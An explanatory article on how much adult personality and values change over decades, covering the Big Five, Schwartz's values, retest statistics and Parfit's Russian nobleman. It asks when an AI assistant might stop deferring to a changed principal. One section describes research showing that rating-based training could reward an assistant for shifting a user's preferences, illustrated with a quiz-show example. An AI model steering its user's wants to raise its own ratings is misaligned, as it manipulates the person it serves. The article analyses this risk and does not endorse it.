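# How much adult personality and values change across a lifetime

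## What researchers measure when they ask whether a person has changed

Adults' personalities and values change slowly, and some people change far more than others. Psychologists measure this change by giving the same people the same questionnaire years or decades apart. Their results can help estimate how different someone who sets up an AI assistant at 30 will be if they are still giving it orders at 60.

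Suppose a person sets up an assistant when young and still gives it instructions at 60. The assistant acts on this person's behalf, which makes the person its principal. The usual reason for it to obey the 60-year-old is that this is the same person who set it up, and following instructions for that reason is identity-based deference. The reason weakens as fewer memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits link the older person to the younger one. Philosophers call the number and strength of these links psychological connectedness. Questionnaires measure only part of it, and they measure traits and values best.

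### Traits and the Big Five

A personality trait is a fairly lasting pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves. Dictionaries hold a great many words for such patterns, and the words overlap. Sociable people tend to be friendly and gregarious as well, so a single dimension can stand for all three, as the open textbook chapter *Personality Traits* explains. With factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups descriptions which tend to go together, researchers boiled the list down to five broad traits, the Big Five:

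- Extraversion: at a party, an extravert walks up to strangers and starts talking.
- Agreeableness: an agreeable person gives up a Saturday to help a neighbour move house.
- Conscientiousness: a conscientious person files the tax return weeks early.
- Neuroticism: a person high in this trait lies awake over a mild criticism. Many studies score the opposite end and call it emotional stability.
- Openness to experience: an open person takes up the cello at 50, or reads novels from countries they have never visited.

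Long studies often began before these labels became standard. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) followed up Americans who had filled in a personality inventory in high school in 1960. Its ten scales had everyday names such as Tidiness, Calmness and Social Sensitivity, which later researchers matched to conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness. A 50-year study is also limited by decisions made at the start. The 1960 staff reduced each answer on a five-point scale to a yes or a no and kept only the totals for nearly everyone, so the follow-up had to score its answers in the same crude way.

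### Values and Schwartz's circle

Most psychologists who study values now use Shalom Schwartz's theory. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends. An attitude usually has a particular object, such as a tax or a politician.

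Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive and well. It is hard to prove that such a list is complete, but when researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were missing, all the additions fitted under the existing ten.

| Higher-order group | Basic value | What the person holds important |
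|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge |
| Between the groups above and below | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
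| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint: not upsetting others or breaking rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

The order of the rows matters because the ten values form a circle, in which universalism sits next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, as when a promotion serves both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone who pursues personal success has less time to help people in need, and someone who seeks novelty will tend to weaken old customs. These conflicts form two main oppositions, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz found evidence for this structure in samples from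 67 countries. The circle also helps researchers judge change. A person who comes to care more about stimulation will probably care less about tradition, and a move across the circle is a bigger change than a move to the next value.

Researchers measure values with two main questionnaires. The older Schwartz Value Survey lists more than 50 abstract items, such as "social justice", and people rate each as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). It is long, and Schwartz (2003) concedes in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that people with little schooling struggle with it. The Portrait Values Questionnaire replaces the abstract items with descriptions of people, such as someone who looks for adventures and likes to take risks. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very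 much like me" to "not like me at all". The European Social Survey, which polls new samples of Europeans every two years, used a 21-item version from 2002 onwards.

Scoring takes one more step than simple averaging. Suppose someone rates the two benevolence portraits 6 and 5 on a scale where 6 is the highest mark, for a raw score of 5.5. That high score may not mean benevolence is a priority, because some people say "like me" to nearly everything. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the scale, therefore recommends subtracting the person's own average over all 21 items whenever the aim is to compare priorities. If that average is 4.5, benevolence scores +1.0; if it is 5.5, benevolence scores zero, which means it is no higher than the person's average. Because the scores are centred in this way, one value can rise only if at least one other falls. Traits have no such limit,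 so a person can become calmer, kinder and tidier at the same time.

The survey has recently replaced its questionnaire. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-item version with shorter, gender-neutral portraits, which can also give scores for a finer set of 19 values. Old and new scores are not directly comparable, so the series that began in 2002 ends. When the team tested the new items on 21 people in Germany, several Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they are in the present. The team added the word "now" to the instructions.

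### How a trait differs from a value

Creativity can be a trait or a value. A person with the trait does creative things, while a person with the value thinks creativity matters and would like to be creative, but may never do anything creative. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, pooled 60 studies that measured both traits and values and found links that made sense but were generally not large. They expected the strongest links for openness to experience, which has the most to do with thinking, and the weakest for emotional stability, which is mostly about feeling. The pooled results supported this.

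Researchers need separate evidence about traits and values because either can change without the other. For example, a person might grow much more orderly over 30 years and still want the same things.

### Four meanings of "change"

Even with a good questionnaire, the question "how much do people change?" has at least four answers. For example, a researcher might score five imaginary 30-year-olds for conscientiousness from 0 to 10. Here are two ways the same people might score at 60.

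| | At 30 | At 60, if all mature alike | At 60, if they go separate ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bruno | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Dev | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Esther | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Class average | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Correlation with scores at 30 | | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Mean-level change is the shift in the group's average. It is two points if all mature alike and nothing if they go separate ways.

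Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at the two dates, and it shows whether they keep their places relative to one another. When everybody gains two points, the average rises but stability is perfect, because Esther is still the most conscientious and Ada the least. When their scores move in different directions, the average stays the same, but the scores at 30 don't help predict the scores at 60.

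Individual change is each person's own gain or loss. In the last column, Ada has gained three points, Dev has lost three and Esther's score is unchanged, but you can't see these differences in the average. Bruno's one-point gain may be measurement error, reflecting only a good mood on the day. Researchers call a change reliable only when it is too large for such error to explain.

Profile stability is the degree to which the order of traits or values within one person stays the same over time, without comparison to other people. Suppose Carla's traits at 30, from highest to lowest, were openness, agreeableness, extraversion, neuroticism and conscientiousness. By 60, conscientiousness has risen to third, ahead of extraversion and neuroticism, so the correlation between her two orderings is 0.7. Her profile could change this way even if all five classmates had matured alike and she had stayed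 in the middle of the class for conscientiousness.

Profile correlations need a baseline, because most people have roughly similar profiles. Damian and colleagues paired teenagers' profiles at random with the profiles of 67-year-olds. Although the pairs were mostly different people, their profiles correlated at 0.25 on average. After the researchers subtracted the typical profile for each age, the average fell to about 0.01. A raw correlation of 0.25 between one person's profiles over a lifetime is therefore no higher than one would expect between strangers.

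An assistant serves one person, so individual change and profile stability come closest to measuring what matters for its work. However, the two most widely used measures are mean-level change and rank-order stability, and estimating the odds for a single adult from them takes some arithmetic.

### Ageing or generation

Comparing young and old people tested on the same day is a quick way to study change, but it cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth year. Today's 60-year-olds have lived longer than today's 30-year-olds, and they also grew up in a different time. Differences that come from year of birth are called cohort effects.

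The problem is especially awkward with values, because the rival explanations predict much the same thing. Schwartz lists three reasons why older people might value hedonism less than younger people, as surveys find they do. People who grew up in secure and prosperous decades may value pleasure more throughout their lives, ageing bodies may dull the enjoyment of it, and retirement and widowhood may take away opportunities for it. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) points out that political scientists have tended to attribute such age gaps to differences between generations, while other researchers attribute them to getting older.

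Following the same people over time can help separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used seven surveys of 1,599 Dutch adults between 2008 and 2020. Hedonism did not decline in any generation over those 12 years. Millennials valued it most and the generation born before the end of the Second World War valued it least, so someone who had seen only the 2008 survey could easily have concluded, wrongly, that people value pleasure less as they age. The study measured hedonism with only two items ("a comfortable life" and "pleasure") and covered one rich country.

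Comparing age groups at one date can also understate change. Damian and colleagues had a separate sample of people in their 20s and people in their 60s who took the same personality scales at the same time. The two groups differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores between people. The former high-school students, tested twice, had changed by 0.63 SD on average. Part of the gap may be due to growing up between 16 and the twenties, which the one-date comparison leaves out.

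Even when researchers follow the same people over time, they can't easily separate the effects of aging from those of events that affect the whole country during the study. Leijen and colleagues mention the credit crisis of 2008 and fear of terrorism as possible reasons why their participants came to care more about security.

### Who is left at the end

Long studies also lose participants. *Socioeconomic inequalities in prevalence and development of multimorbidity across adulthood* reports the losses among 5,362 Britons born in one week of March 1946. By age 63, 13.4% had died, 11.1% had withdrawn, 10.6% lived abroad and 5.9% had been untraceable for more than ten years. The American team randomly selected 4,879 of the former students for the follow-up and got usable answers from 1,795, or 37%. The Dutch researchers had 24% left after only 12 years, partly because they kept only people who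 had answered all seven surveys.

People who stay in a long-term study are not quite typical of those who started it. The Americans who stayed had been slightly more vigorous, calm and responsible as teenagers, by about 0.18 SD. The Dutch who stayed were older on average than the full panel (50.0 against 46.3 years in 2008) and slightly better educated. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, a three-year study of Spanish adolescents, found that those who stayed were somewhat more agreeable and more open to experience.

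These differences are small, and the results hardly changed when Damian and colleagues re-ran their analysis with a method that allows for missing people. That is reassuring about the averages, but less so about the rare person who changes enormously, because such methods rely on what researchers already know about the people who left, and most of that dates from before they changed. Someone who joins a closed religious community at 45, or breaks with family and moves abroad, is probably more likely than most to stop responding to surveys. If so, long studies undercount the people for whom "this is the same person" would be the weakest reason to obey.

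## How much change would make someone a different principal

Before counting how many people become a different principal, a researcher has to decide how much change is enough. Depending on that threshold, the share of people who become a different principal between 30 and 60 can range from nobody to nearly everyone. It makes sense to set the threshold before seeing the results, because a researcher who sets it afterward can get almost any answer.

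### Connectedness and the Russian nobleman

The idea of psychological connectedness comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He counts direct connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. He calls connectedness strong when someone has at least half as many of these connections from one day to the next as nearly every actual person has.

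Parfit had few memories of his experiences from 20 years earlier and no longer had strong psychological connections to himself at that time, but he had no doubt that he was the same person. He explains this with a second relation, psychological continuity, which is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 60 may remember nothing of her 30th birthday, but she remembers yesterday, yesterday she remembered the day before, and the chain continues back to that birthday.

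Continuity can't serve as a threshold, because the chain never breaks in an ordinary life. A principal could change religion, politics and most of their habits and still be fully continuous with the person who set up the assistant. Parfit also argues that continuity can't be all we care about, because most people would be appalled to learn that two days from now they will remember only what happens tomorrow, even though the chain of memory would survive.

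People value some connections much more than others, so counting them isn't enough either. Parfit would gladly lose his untidiness, his laziness and his fear of flying. But he imagines someone who finds meaning in life only through the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner. For that person, merging with a Wagner-hating conservative might be nearly as bad as death.

Parfit's best-known case on this subject is a young Russian of the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard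 the man who asks for her consent as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she might plausibly refuse, reasoning that she gave her promise to the young man and only he could release her from it.

An assistant that the young man had set up would be in much the same position as the wife. Usually a person's later instruction overrides an earlier one, which counts against her refusing the older Russian. If a general orders troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, then orders a retreat, Parfit says they should retreat. A friend who has been asked never to give someone cigarettes can refuse a later request for one, but only because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, and the older Russian's judgement isn't clouded. The wife can refuse him only if she believes that, in some sense, he is not the man to whom she made her promise.

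Parfit compares talk of earlier and later selves to dividing English history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England. He doesn't claim that the older Russian is literally another person. Such talk works well when there is a sharp break but badly when the change is smooth. In an earlier paper, Parfit (1973) wrote that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and that in its nature it has degrees. He also concedes that no fixed criteria settle when a new self begins, and that people can abuse the idea, for example by blaming a past self for a bank robbery they committed that morning.

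In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) argues that the case fails even on Parfit's own terms. If the later self can't release the wife from a promise made to the younger self, then the younger self can't commit the later one either, and the young man had no right to sign away what his later self would inherit. The wife has also had 20 years to change, so perhaps the promise no longer binds her. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he should have at least some power to release her.

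Beck's first point is the most damaging to the view that an assistant should side with a person's younger self against their older self. If 30 years of change weaken a 60-year-old's claim to speak for their 30-year-old self, they also weaken the 30-year-old's claim to decide for the 60-year-old.

### Views on which the changed person is the same one

Many philosophers would say that the older Russian is plainly the same man. On bodily accounts, a person lasts as long as their living body does, or as long as enough of their brain does. On a related view, each of us is a human animal, and an animal can survive any change of politics. Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* surveys both bodily accounts and narrative ones, such as the philosopher Marya Schechtman's. On a narrative account, someone remains the same person partly because of the shape or unity of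 their life story. A religious conversion can be part of that story if the person can make sense of how it came about.

Parfit could accept much of the bodily view, since he agrees that he is the same person he was 20 years ago. But he disagrees about how much follows from that. The survival of one body may settle who owns the estates, but it doesn't settle whether the wife would be loyal to the man she made her promise to if she gave in.

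The narrative view has a different difficulty because the story depends on who tells it. The older Russian can say that he outgrew a youthful enthusiasm, while the younger one called the same change corruption before it happened, and both stories are coherent. Still, the view suggests that an assistant could usefully ask whether a principal can explain how they got from their old aims to their new ones. A principal who can explain this has a stronger link to the past than one who can't.

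### Which changes people think alter identity

Philosophers' intuitions about such cases may not be typical. In *The essential moral self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols tested the intuitions of ordinary Americans in five experiments. In the last, which is the closest to a long-lived assistant's situation, they asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend they had last seen 40 years earlier, when he was 25. Participants read a list of 56 changes and rated how much each would alter the friend's "true self", from 0% (no impact) to 100% (completely).

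| Kind of change | Average rating | Highest-rated example |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 62.3 | Racist (74.1) |
| Personality | 45.3 | Adventurous (50.2) |
| Basic cognition | 38.1 | Worse attention span (44.6) |
| Memory | 36.1 | Faded childhood memories (48.5) |
| Desires and preferences | 31.1 | Reduced libido (38.4) |
| Perception | 29.7 | No sensation in arms or legs (43.5) |

Every moral change scored higher than every nonmoral change. The moral changes included becoming spiritual (64.0), which suggests that people would see a religious conversion as a serious change of identity.

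The other experiments used stranger stories and found the same pattern. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident, and rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his conscience, the only version in which the average was on the "no longer Jim" side of the midpoint.

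The categories "morality" and "personality" in these studies don't match the Big Five traits. In an experiment about pills that remove a single trait, independent coders put conscientiousness in the moral group. In the study of the old friend, the moral traits included generosity and forgiveness, which most questionnaires place under agreeableness. So people would probably think a large fall in agreeableness or conscientiousness changes someone's identity more than an equal fall in extraversion.

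Gilad Feldman and Chung Hin Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report that they replicated the basic result and extended the study to compare morality with ideology and religion.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, who had a family member with a neurodegenerative disease. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The relatives rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits, and the researchers analysed the 15 most closely related to morality and the 15 least related to it. The relatives also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average answer to that question was 4.2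 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia.

In a statistical model that included the symptoms together, moral change was by far the strongest predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardized coefficient of 0.73. Relatives who reported one SD more moral change also reported about 0.73 SD more identity change, when the other symptoms were equal. Difficulty with language had a small effect (0.15). Memory loss and change in the traits unrelated to morality had no measurable effect.

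These results are more persuasive than answers about brain transplants, but they have limits. The volunteers came from online support groups and described the disease and its effect on identity in a single sitting. A spouse who already felt they were living with a stranger may therefore have remembered the moral changes more vividly. The researchers also note that people may judge themselves differently from how they judge others. Someone who lost all their memories might feel a greater loss of identity than their friends would expect.

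The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, used the story of a railroad worker who survived an iron spike through the head in 1848. Half of 140 participants read that a kind Phineas became cruel, and the other half that a cruel Phineas became kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. Tobia then gave 140 people either Parfit's Russian or a reversed version, in which a young anti-socialist later wants to give the land away. The average was 3.63 for the man who lost his socialism and 2.85 for the man who gained it.

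All four averages are below the midpoint of 4, so people leaned towards "same person" even when the change was for the worse. The effect is also a problem for an assistant, because whether a change is an improvement depends on who is judging. A landowner might have scored the two Russians the opposite way. An assistant that relied on such intuitions would tend to treat its principal as a new person when they adopted views it disapproved of, but not when they adopted its own.

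*One—But Not the Same* sets out critics' more basic objection, that "the same person" can mean either the same individual or someone much like before. A woman who says her brother is a different man since the divorce still thinks he is the same individual. If participants meant only that the friend or patient was no longer similar, the experiments provide no evidence about whether one individual had replaced another. That would be a serious problem for a theory of identity, but it matters less here because connectedness is largely a matter of similarity, and the experiments still show which differences people care about.

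In a research poster, Matthew Taylor, Christopher Kalbach and David Rose offer a rival explanation for the moral results. They describe three studies in which they separated a person's moral character from their purpose. In one story, a hacker of bad character named Stanley has an accident, and the versions differed in whether he kept his purpose and whether he kept his bad character. They concluded that purpose directly affects judgments of identity and that morality does not. If they are right, a change in what someone's life is for may matter more than a change in how good they are.

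### Three working thresholds

No single cut-off captures all this, so it is better to use three and see how far the answers differ:

1. A shift of at least 1 SD on a trait or a basic value.
2. A value ranking that no longer resembles the old one, with profile stability near or below zero.
3. The reversal of a commitment on which the original instructions rested.

The first threshold, a shift of 1 SD, is the easiest to apply because most long studies report change in SDs or figures that convert to them. It is also a large change for one person. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 1 SD takes someone from the middle of the population to above about 84% of it. Two people picked at random differ by about 1.1 SD on average, so someone who shifts by 1 SD differs from their younger self on that trait almost as much as two strangers typically differ from each other.

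This threshold probably counts too many people as different principals, partly because it treats all traits and both directions of change alike. An anxious person who becomes 1 SD calmer has crossed it, but few people would think the assistant had acquired a new principal. Measuring five traits and ten values also gives each person 15 chances to cross it, so the share of people who change this much on at least one of them will be well above the share for any single trait.

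**The second threshold is a new value ranking.** It depends on the whole pattern of what someone wants, so one isolated change is less likely to meet it. The example below shows how an imaginary person ranks Schwartz's ten values at 30 and again at 60.

| Value | Rank at 30 | Rank at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 3 |
| Stimulation | 2 | 9 |
| Universalism | 3 | 6 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 8 |
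| Benevolence | 5 | 1 |
| Achievement | 6 | 7 |
| Power | 7 | 10 |
| Security | 8 | 2 |
| Conformity | 9 | 5 |
| Tradition | 10 | 4 |

The correlation between the two rankings is −0.16, so what this person cared about at 30 would be a slightly misleading guide to what they care about at 60. An assistant that kept pursuing the old priorities would get a great deal wrong.

Even strangers' profiles resemble each other a little, so someone whose profile has a raw correlation of zero with their earlier one is less like their younger self than a typical stranger would be. A raw correlation of zero is therefore a stricter test than a correlation of zero after researchers subtract the average profile.

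Rankings can also mislead. If someone's first and last values trade places and the other eight stay put, the correlation between the old and new rankings falls from 1 to 0.02. A person who cares about all ten values almost equally can rank them differently every week without having changed.

The biggest problem is that the second threshold would probably miss the change in Parfit's Russian. Suppose universalism, the value closest to his socialism, drops from first place to fifth, and the four values just below it each move up one place. The correlation between his old and new rankings is still 0.88. By this measure he has hardly changed, although he now wants to undo what he asked his wife to protect.

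**A reversed commitment.** The third threshold, meant for cases like his, is crossed when the person turns against a commitment that motivated the original instructions. Suppose a committed vegetarian tells an assistant to send a tenth of their income to animal charities, and 20 years later buys a cattle farm. Their personality may be much the same, but their reason for the instruction is gone. This threshold fits Parfit's argument and the experiments on morality and purpose better than the other two do.

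A change in the commitments behind a person's instructions is much harder to measure, however, because no standard questionnaire covers them. Researchers have to rely on public changes, such as leaving a religion or joining a violent movement, so they miss many private reversals. People also remember their past beliefs poorly, so the assistant would need a record from the start of which commitments mattered.

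A deeper objection is that changing one's mind is a normal, and often good, use of one's judgement. If the vegetarian changed course after years of reading about farming and nutrition, an assistant that treated them as a stranger would be punishing them for learning. A reversal also usually affects only some instructions. The cattle farmer's assistant, for example, has no reason to doubt the farmer's instructions about dental appointments.

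### Reasons to obey that don't depend on sameness

Crossing one of these thresholds gives the assistant less reason to defer to someone on grounds of identity, but it doesn't affect the other reasons to obey them. The most obvious is present consent. The 60-year-old is a competent adult who is using the assistant now, which gives them a claim to direct it even if they have nothing in common with the person who set it up.

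Ownership and legal relationships also survive a change in values. If the assistant manages a bank account, the account belongs to the 60-year-old however their values have changed. Tobia points out that even people inclined to call the older Russian a different man would confidently say that his wife is still his wife. Beck had described the absurd alternative, in which the husband's change of heart counts as his death and makes her a widow.

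People don't always keep these reasons apart. In an experiment by Tobia, a man called John gives brain scans, genetic material and personal memories to a research project, with the right to have them destroyed. After an accident and brain surgery, his character is transformed, and he asks to have them destroyed. On a scale from 1 (he is John and may destroy them) to 7 (he isn't and may not), the average answer was 2.77 when John had become kind and 3.80 when he had become cruel. But the scale combined the two issues, so participants couldn't answer that he was a different man who still had that right.

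The original agreement can also settle the matter in advance. Parfit suggests a promise in the form "I shall help you, and all of your later selves", which remains binding however much the person receiving it changes. Someone setting up an assistant could use the same wording. They could instead, like the Russian, ask it to resist a later self, though Beck's objection then fully applies. The case for following the earlier instruction is strongest when something has impaired the later person's judgement, as with the cigarettes or in advanced dementia.

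### When the assistant helps to cause the change

Parfit's Russian lost his ideals without his wife's influence, but an AI assistant that talks to someone every day for 30 years may well influence what they come to want. This problem can be stated mathematically.

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores the results. The reward function normally stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaced it with a family of reward functions, one for each setting θ of what the person wants. The rule for what happens next becomes

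T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next state *and* the next preferences, given the present state s, the present preferences θ and the AI's action a. Because the action appears on the right-hand side, what the AI does today can alter what the person wants tomorrow.

The paper argues that existing ways of aligning AI systems with human wishes may then systematically reward questionable influence. In a made-up example, an assistant picks a programme for someone every evening. At first they rate documentaries 6 and quiz shows 2. After ten evenings of quiz shows their taste changes, and they rate quiz shows 9 and documentaries 1. Over 100 evenings, showing only documentaries would earn 600 points. Showing only quiz shows would earn 830, with 20 from the first ten evenings and 810 from the other 90. Training that rewards high ratings would therefore favour changing the person,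 even though 100 quiz shows are worth only 200 points by their original taste.

Scoring everything by the original taste removes that incentive, but if the person comes to love quiz shows through a new friend, the assistant will keep serving documentaries that they now rate 1. It would be treating the 30-year-old as the only real principal, which is the mistake Beck found in the Russian's plan.

On one version of the psychological account in Parfit's book, someone's character can change radically without breaking psychological continuity if the change has a normal cause, such as growing older or responding to experience. Radical and unwanted changes produced by direct tampering with the brain would break it. Persuasion by an assistant falls somewhere between the two, so an assistant has good reason to be warier of a change it probably helped to produce than of an equally large change that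 came from marriage, work or bereavement. The long-running studies mostly followed people who had no AI assistant, so they are little help in judging how common assistant-influenced changes will be.

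## Turning study results into the odds that one person changes

One threshold from the previous section is a shift of at least 1 SD on a trait or value. Long studies rarely report how many people moved that far. They usually report rank-order stability as a retest correlation, r, and a short calculation turns r into the chance that one person crosses the threshold.

### From a correlation to a chance

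Suppose that people's scores on some trait are equally spread out at both dates, with an SD of s. Each person's change is their second score minus their first. The variance of a set of numbers is the square of its SD, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here equals r × s × s. So

variance of change = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2(1 − r)s²

Taking the square root, and measuring in units of s, gives

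SD of change = √(2(1 − r))

The SD of change is zero when r is 1, because everyone has changed by the same amount, if at all. It rises to 1.41 when r is 0, where a person's earlier and later scores differ as much as the scores of two strangers.

The next step is the chance of moving more than k SD in either direction. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero,

chance = 2 × [1 − Φ(k ÷ √(2(1 − r)))]

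where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. For r = 0.8, the SD of change is √0.4, or 0.63. A shift of 1 SD is therefore 1.58 times the typical change, and about 5.7% of a bell curve lies beyond that point on each side, which makes 11% in all.

| Retest correlation | SD of change | Moved more than 0.5 SD | More than 1 SD | More than 2 SD |
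|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 26% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 43% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 52% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 58% | 26% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 62% | 32% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 65% | 36% | 7% |
| 0 (strangers) | 1.41 | 72% | 48% | 16% |

The table assumes that the group's average stays put. If the average rises by m, the bell curve is centred on m, and the two directions need separate sums. With d for the SD of change,

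chance = [1 − Φ((k − m) ÷ d)] + Φ((−k − m) ÷ d)

If r = 0.8 and the average rises by 0.3 SD, about 13% of people rise by more than 1 SD and 2% fall by more than 1 SD. The total is 15%, compared with 11% if the average stays the same, and most of these people change in the same direction as the group.

### Measurement error makes people look changeable

Suppose nobody changes, but the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between people and 30% from measurement error. The retest correlation would then be 0.7, and the table would show 20% of people moving more than 1 SD because of measurement error alone.

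Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, derives the general rule:

observed retest correlation = true stability × reliability

Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability gives the true stability, but one observed correlation is not enough to determine both. An observed correlation of 0.63 could come from a true stability of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.7, in which case 3% of people really changed by more than 1 SD. A true stability of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.9 would produce the same correlation, but mean that 20% of people changed that much.

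A third measurement makes it possible to separate real change from measurement error. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), a Replication Index blog post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, explains a method for this that D. R. Heise published in 1969. Real change builds up from one interval to the next, while error lowers each correlation once, however long the interval. The product of the first-to-second and second-to-third correlations therefore includes the error twice, while the first-to-third correlation includes it once. Dividing the product by the first-to-third correlation gives the reliability.

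In a large American study that measured people about every ten years, the correlation between neuroticism scores was 0.78 over the first decade, 0.80 over the second, and 0.72 over the full 20 years. Comparing the three correlations separates measurement error from real change, and gives an estimated reliability of 0.87 and a true 20-year stability of 0.83. Correcting for measurement error lowers the estimated chance that a person shifts by at least 1 SD over 20 years from 18% to 9%.

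The correction can also fail in the other direction. If people misread a question the same way both times, the shared error raises the correlation, and Groh shows that this can make an unreliable questionnaire look reliable. James Conley, who estimated in 1984 that personality traits have a true year-to-year stability of 0.98, raised a similar worry in a comment on Replication Index. The American data implied a yearly stability above 0.99, which he suspected was too high because people had answered the same questionnaire each time.

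### A worked example with Dutch values

Leijen and colleagues studied a Dutch panel that rated the same values seven times over twelve years. The correlation between ratings, averaged across nine values, was 0.532 over the first year and 0.441 over all twelve.

Without correction for measurement error, the correlation of 0.441 gives an SD of change of 1.06, which implies that about 34% of people moved more than 1 SD on a typical value. But the same calculation for the first year gives 30%. It's hard to believe that 30% of Dutch adults shifted this far in one year and that the next eleven years added only four percentage points, so most of the apparent change must be measurement error or passing mood.

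The simplest correction assumes that nobody's values changed in one year, so it treats the one-year correlation as the reliability. Dividing the twelve-year correlation of 0.441 by the one-year correlation of 0.532 gives a true twelve-year stability of about 0.83, and a chance of about 9% that one person changes. If true one-year stability was 0.97, the reliability is 0.532 ÷ 0.97, or 0.55, which lowers true twelve-year stability to 0.80 and raises the chance to about 11%.

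The surveys in between provide a rough check. All six correlations between neighbouring surveys lie between 0.525 and 0.549, even though the gaps range from one year to three. If the scores contained no error and change accumulated, the twelve-year correlation would be about 0.02, the product of all six, but it was 0.441. When Heise's method is extended to seven surveys, reliability is a factor six times in the product and once in the twelve-year correlation, so dividing the product by the twelve-year correlation leaves reliability to the fifth power. This gives a reliability of 0.55, a true stability of 0.80 and a chance of about 12%.

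The estimated chance that a person changed is much higher if reliability is measured with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well the items in a scale agree with one another on a single day. For the seven Dutch values with more than one item, alpha ranged from 0.62 to 0.78 and averaged 0.69. Correcting with alpha gives a stability of only 0.64 for these values and a chance of about 24%. This is higher mainly because correcting with alpha counts a mood that colours all of someone's answers that day as part of their values. Such a mood doesn't make anyone a different principal, so the estimates of 9% to 12% suit the purpose better, though anyone who prefers alpha will conclude that twice as many people changed.

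The correction also changes what "1 SD" means. Raw scores include error, so they are more spread out than people's true values. With a reliability of 0.532, the SD of the true values is √0.532, or 0.73, times the raw SD. The 9% is the chance of moving by one *true* SD, which is the sensible unit because it measures how much people really differ. The chance of moving by a full raw SD is only about 2%.

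These figures assume that the questionnaire was equally reliable in 2008 and 2020. Leijen and colleagues mention that cognitive decline may have made some of the oldest participants' answers less reliable, which would look like a change of values. The figures also assume that one average can represent all nine values. With the same correction, the chance for individual values ranges from about 5% for hedonism and achievement to 13% for stimulation. The formula calls for ordinary correlations rather than the published rank correlations, but converting them changes the results by less than one percentage point.

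The assumption of a bell curve matters most when estimating how many people change enormously. In a hypothetical population where 90% of people never change and the other 10% each get a randomly chosen person's score, the retest correlation is 0.9. From that correlation, the formula predicts that 3% of people move more than 1 SD and about one in 130,000 moves more than 2 SD. The true shares would be 5% and 1.6%. Real populations are much less extreme, but if dramatic change is concentrated in a few people, the formula will substantially underestimate how many of them there are.

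### Testing whether one person has changed

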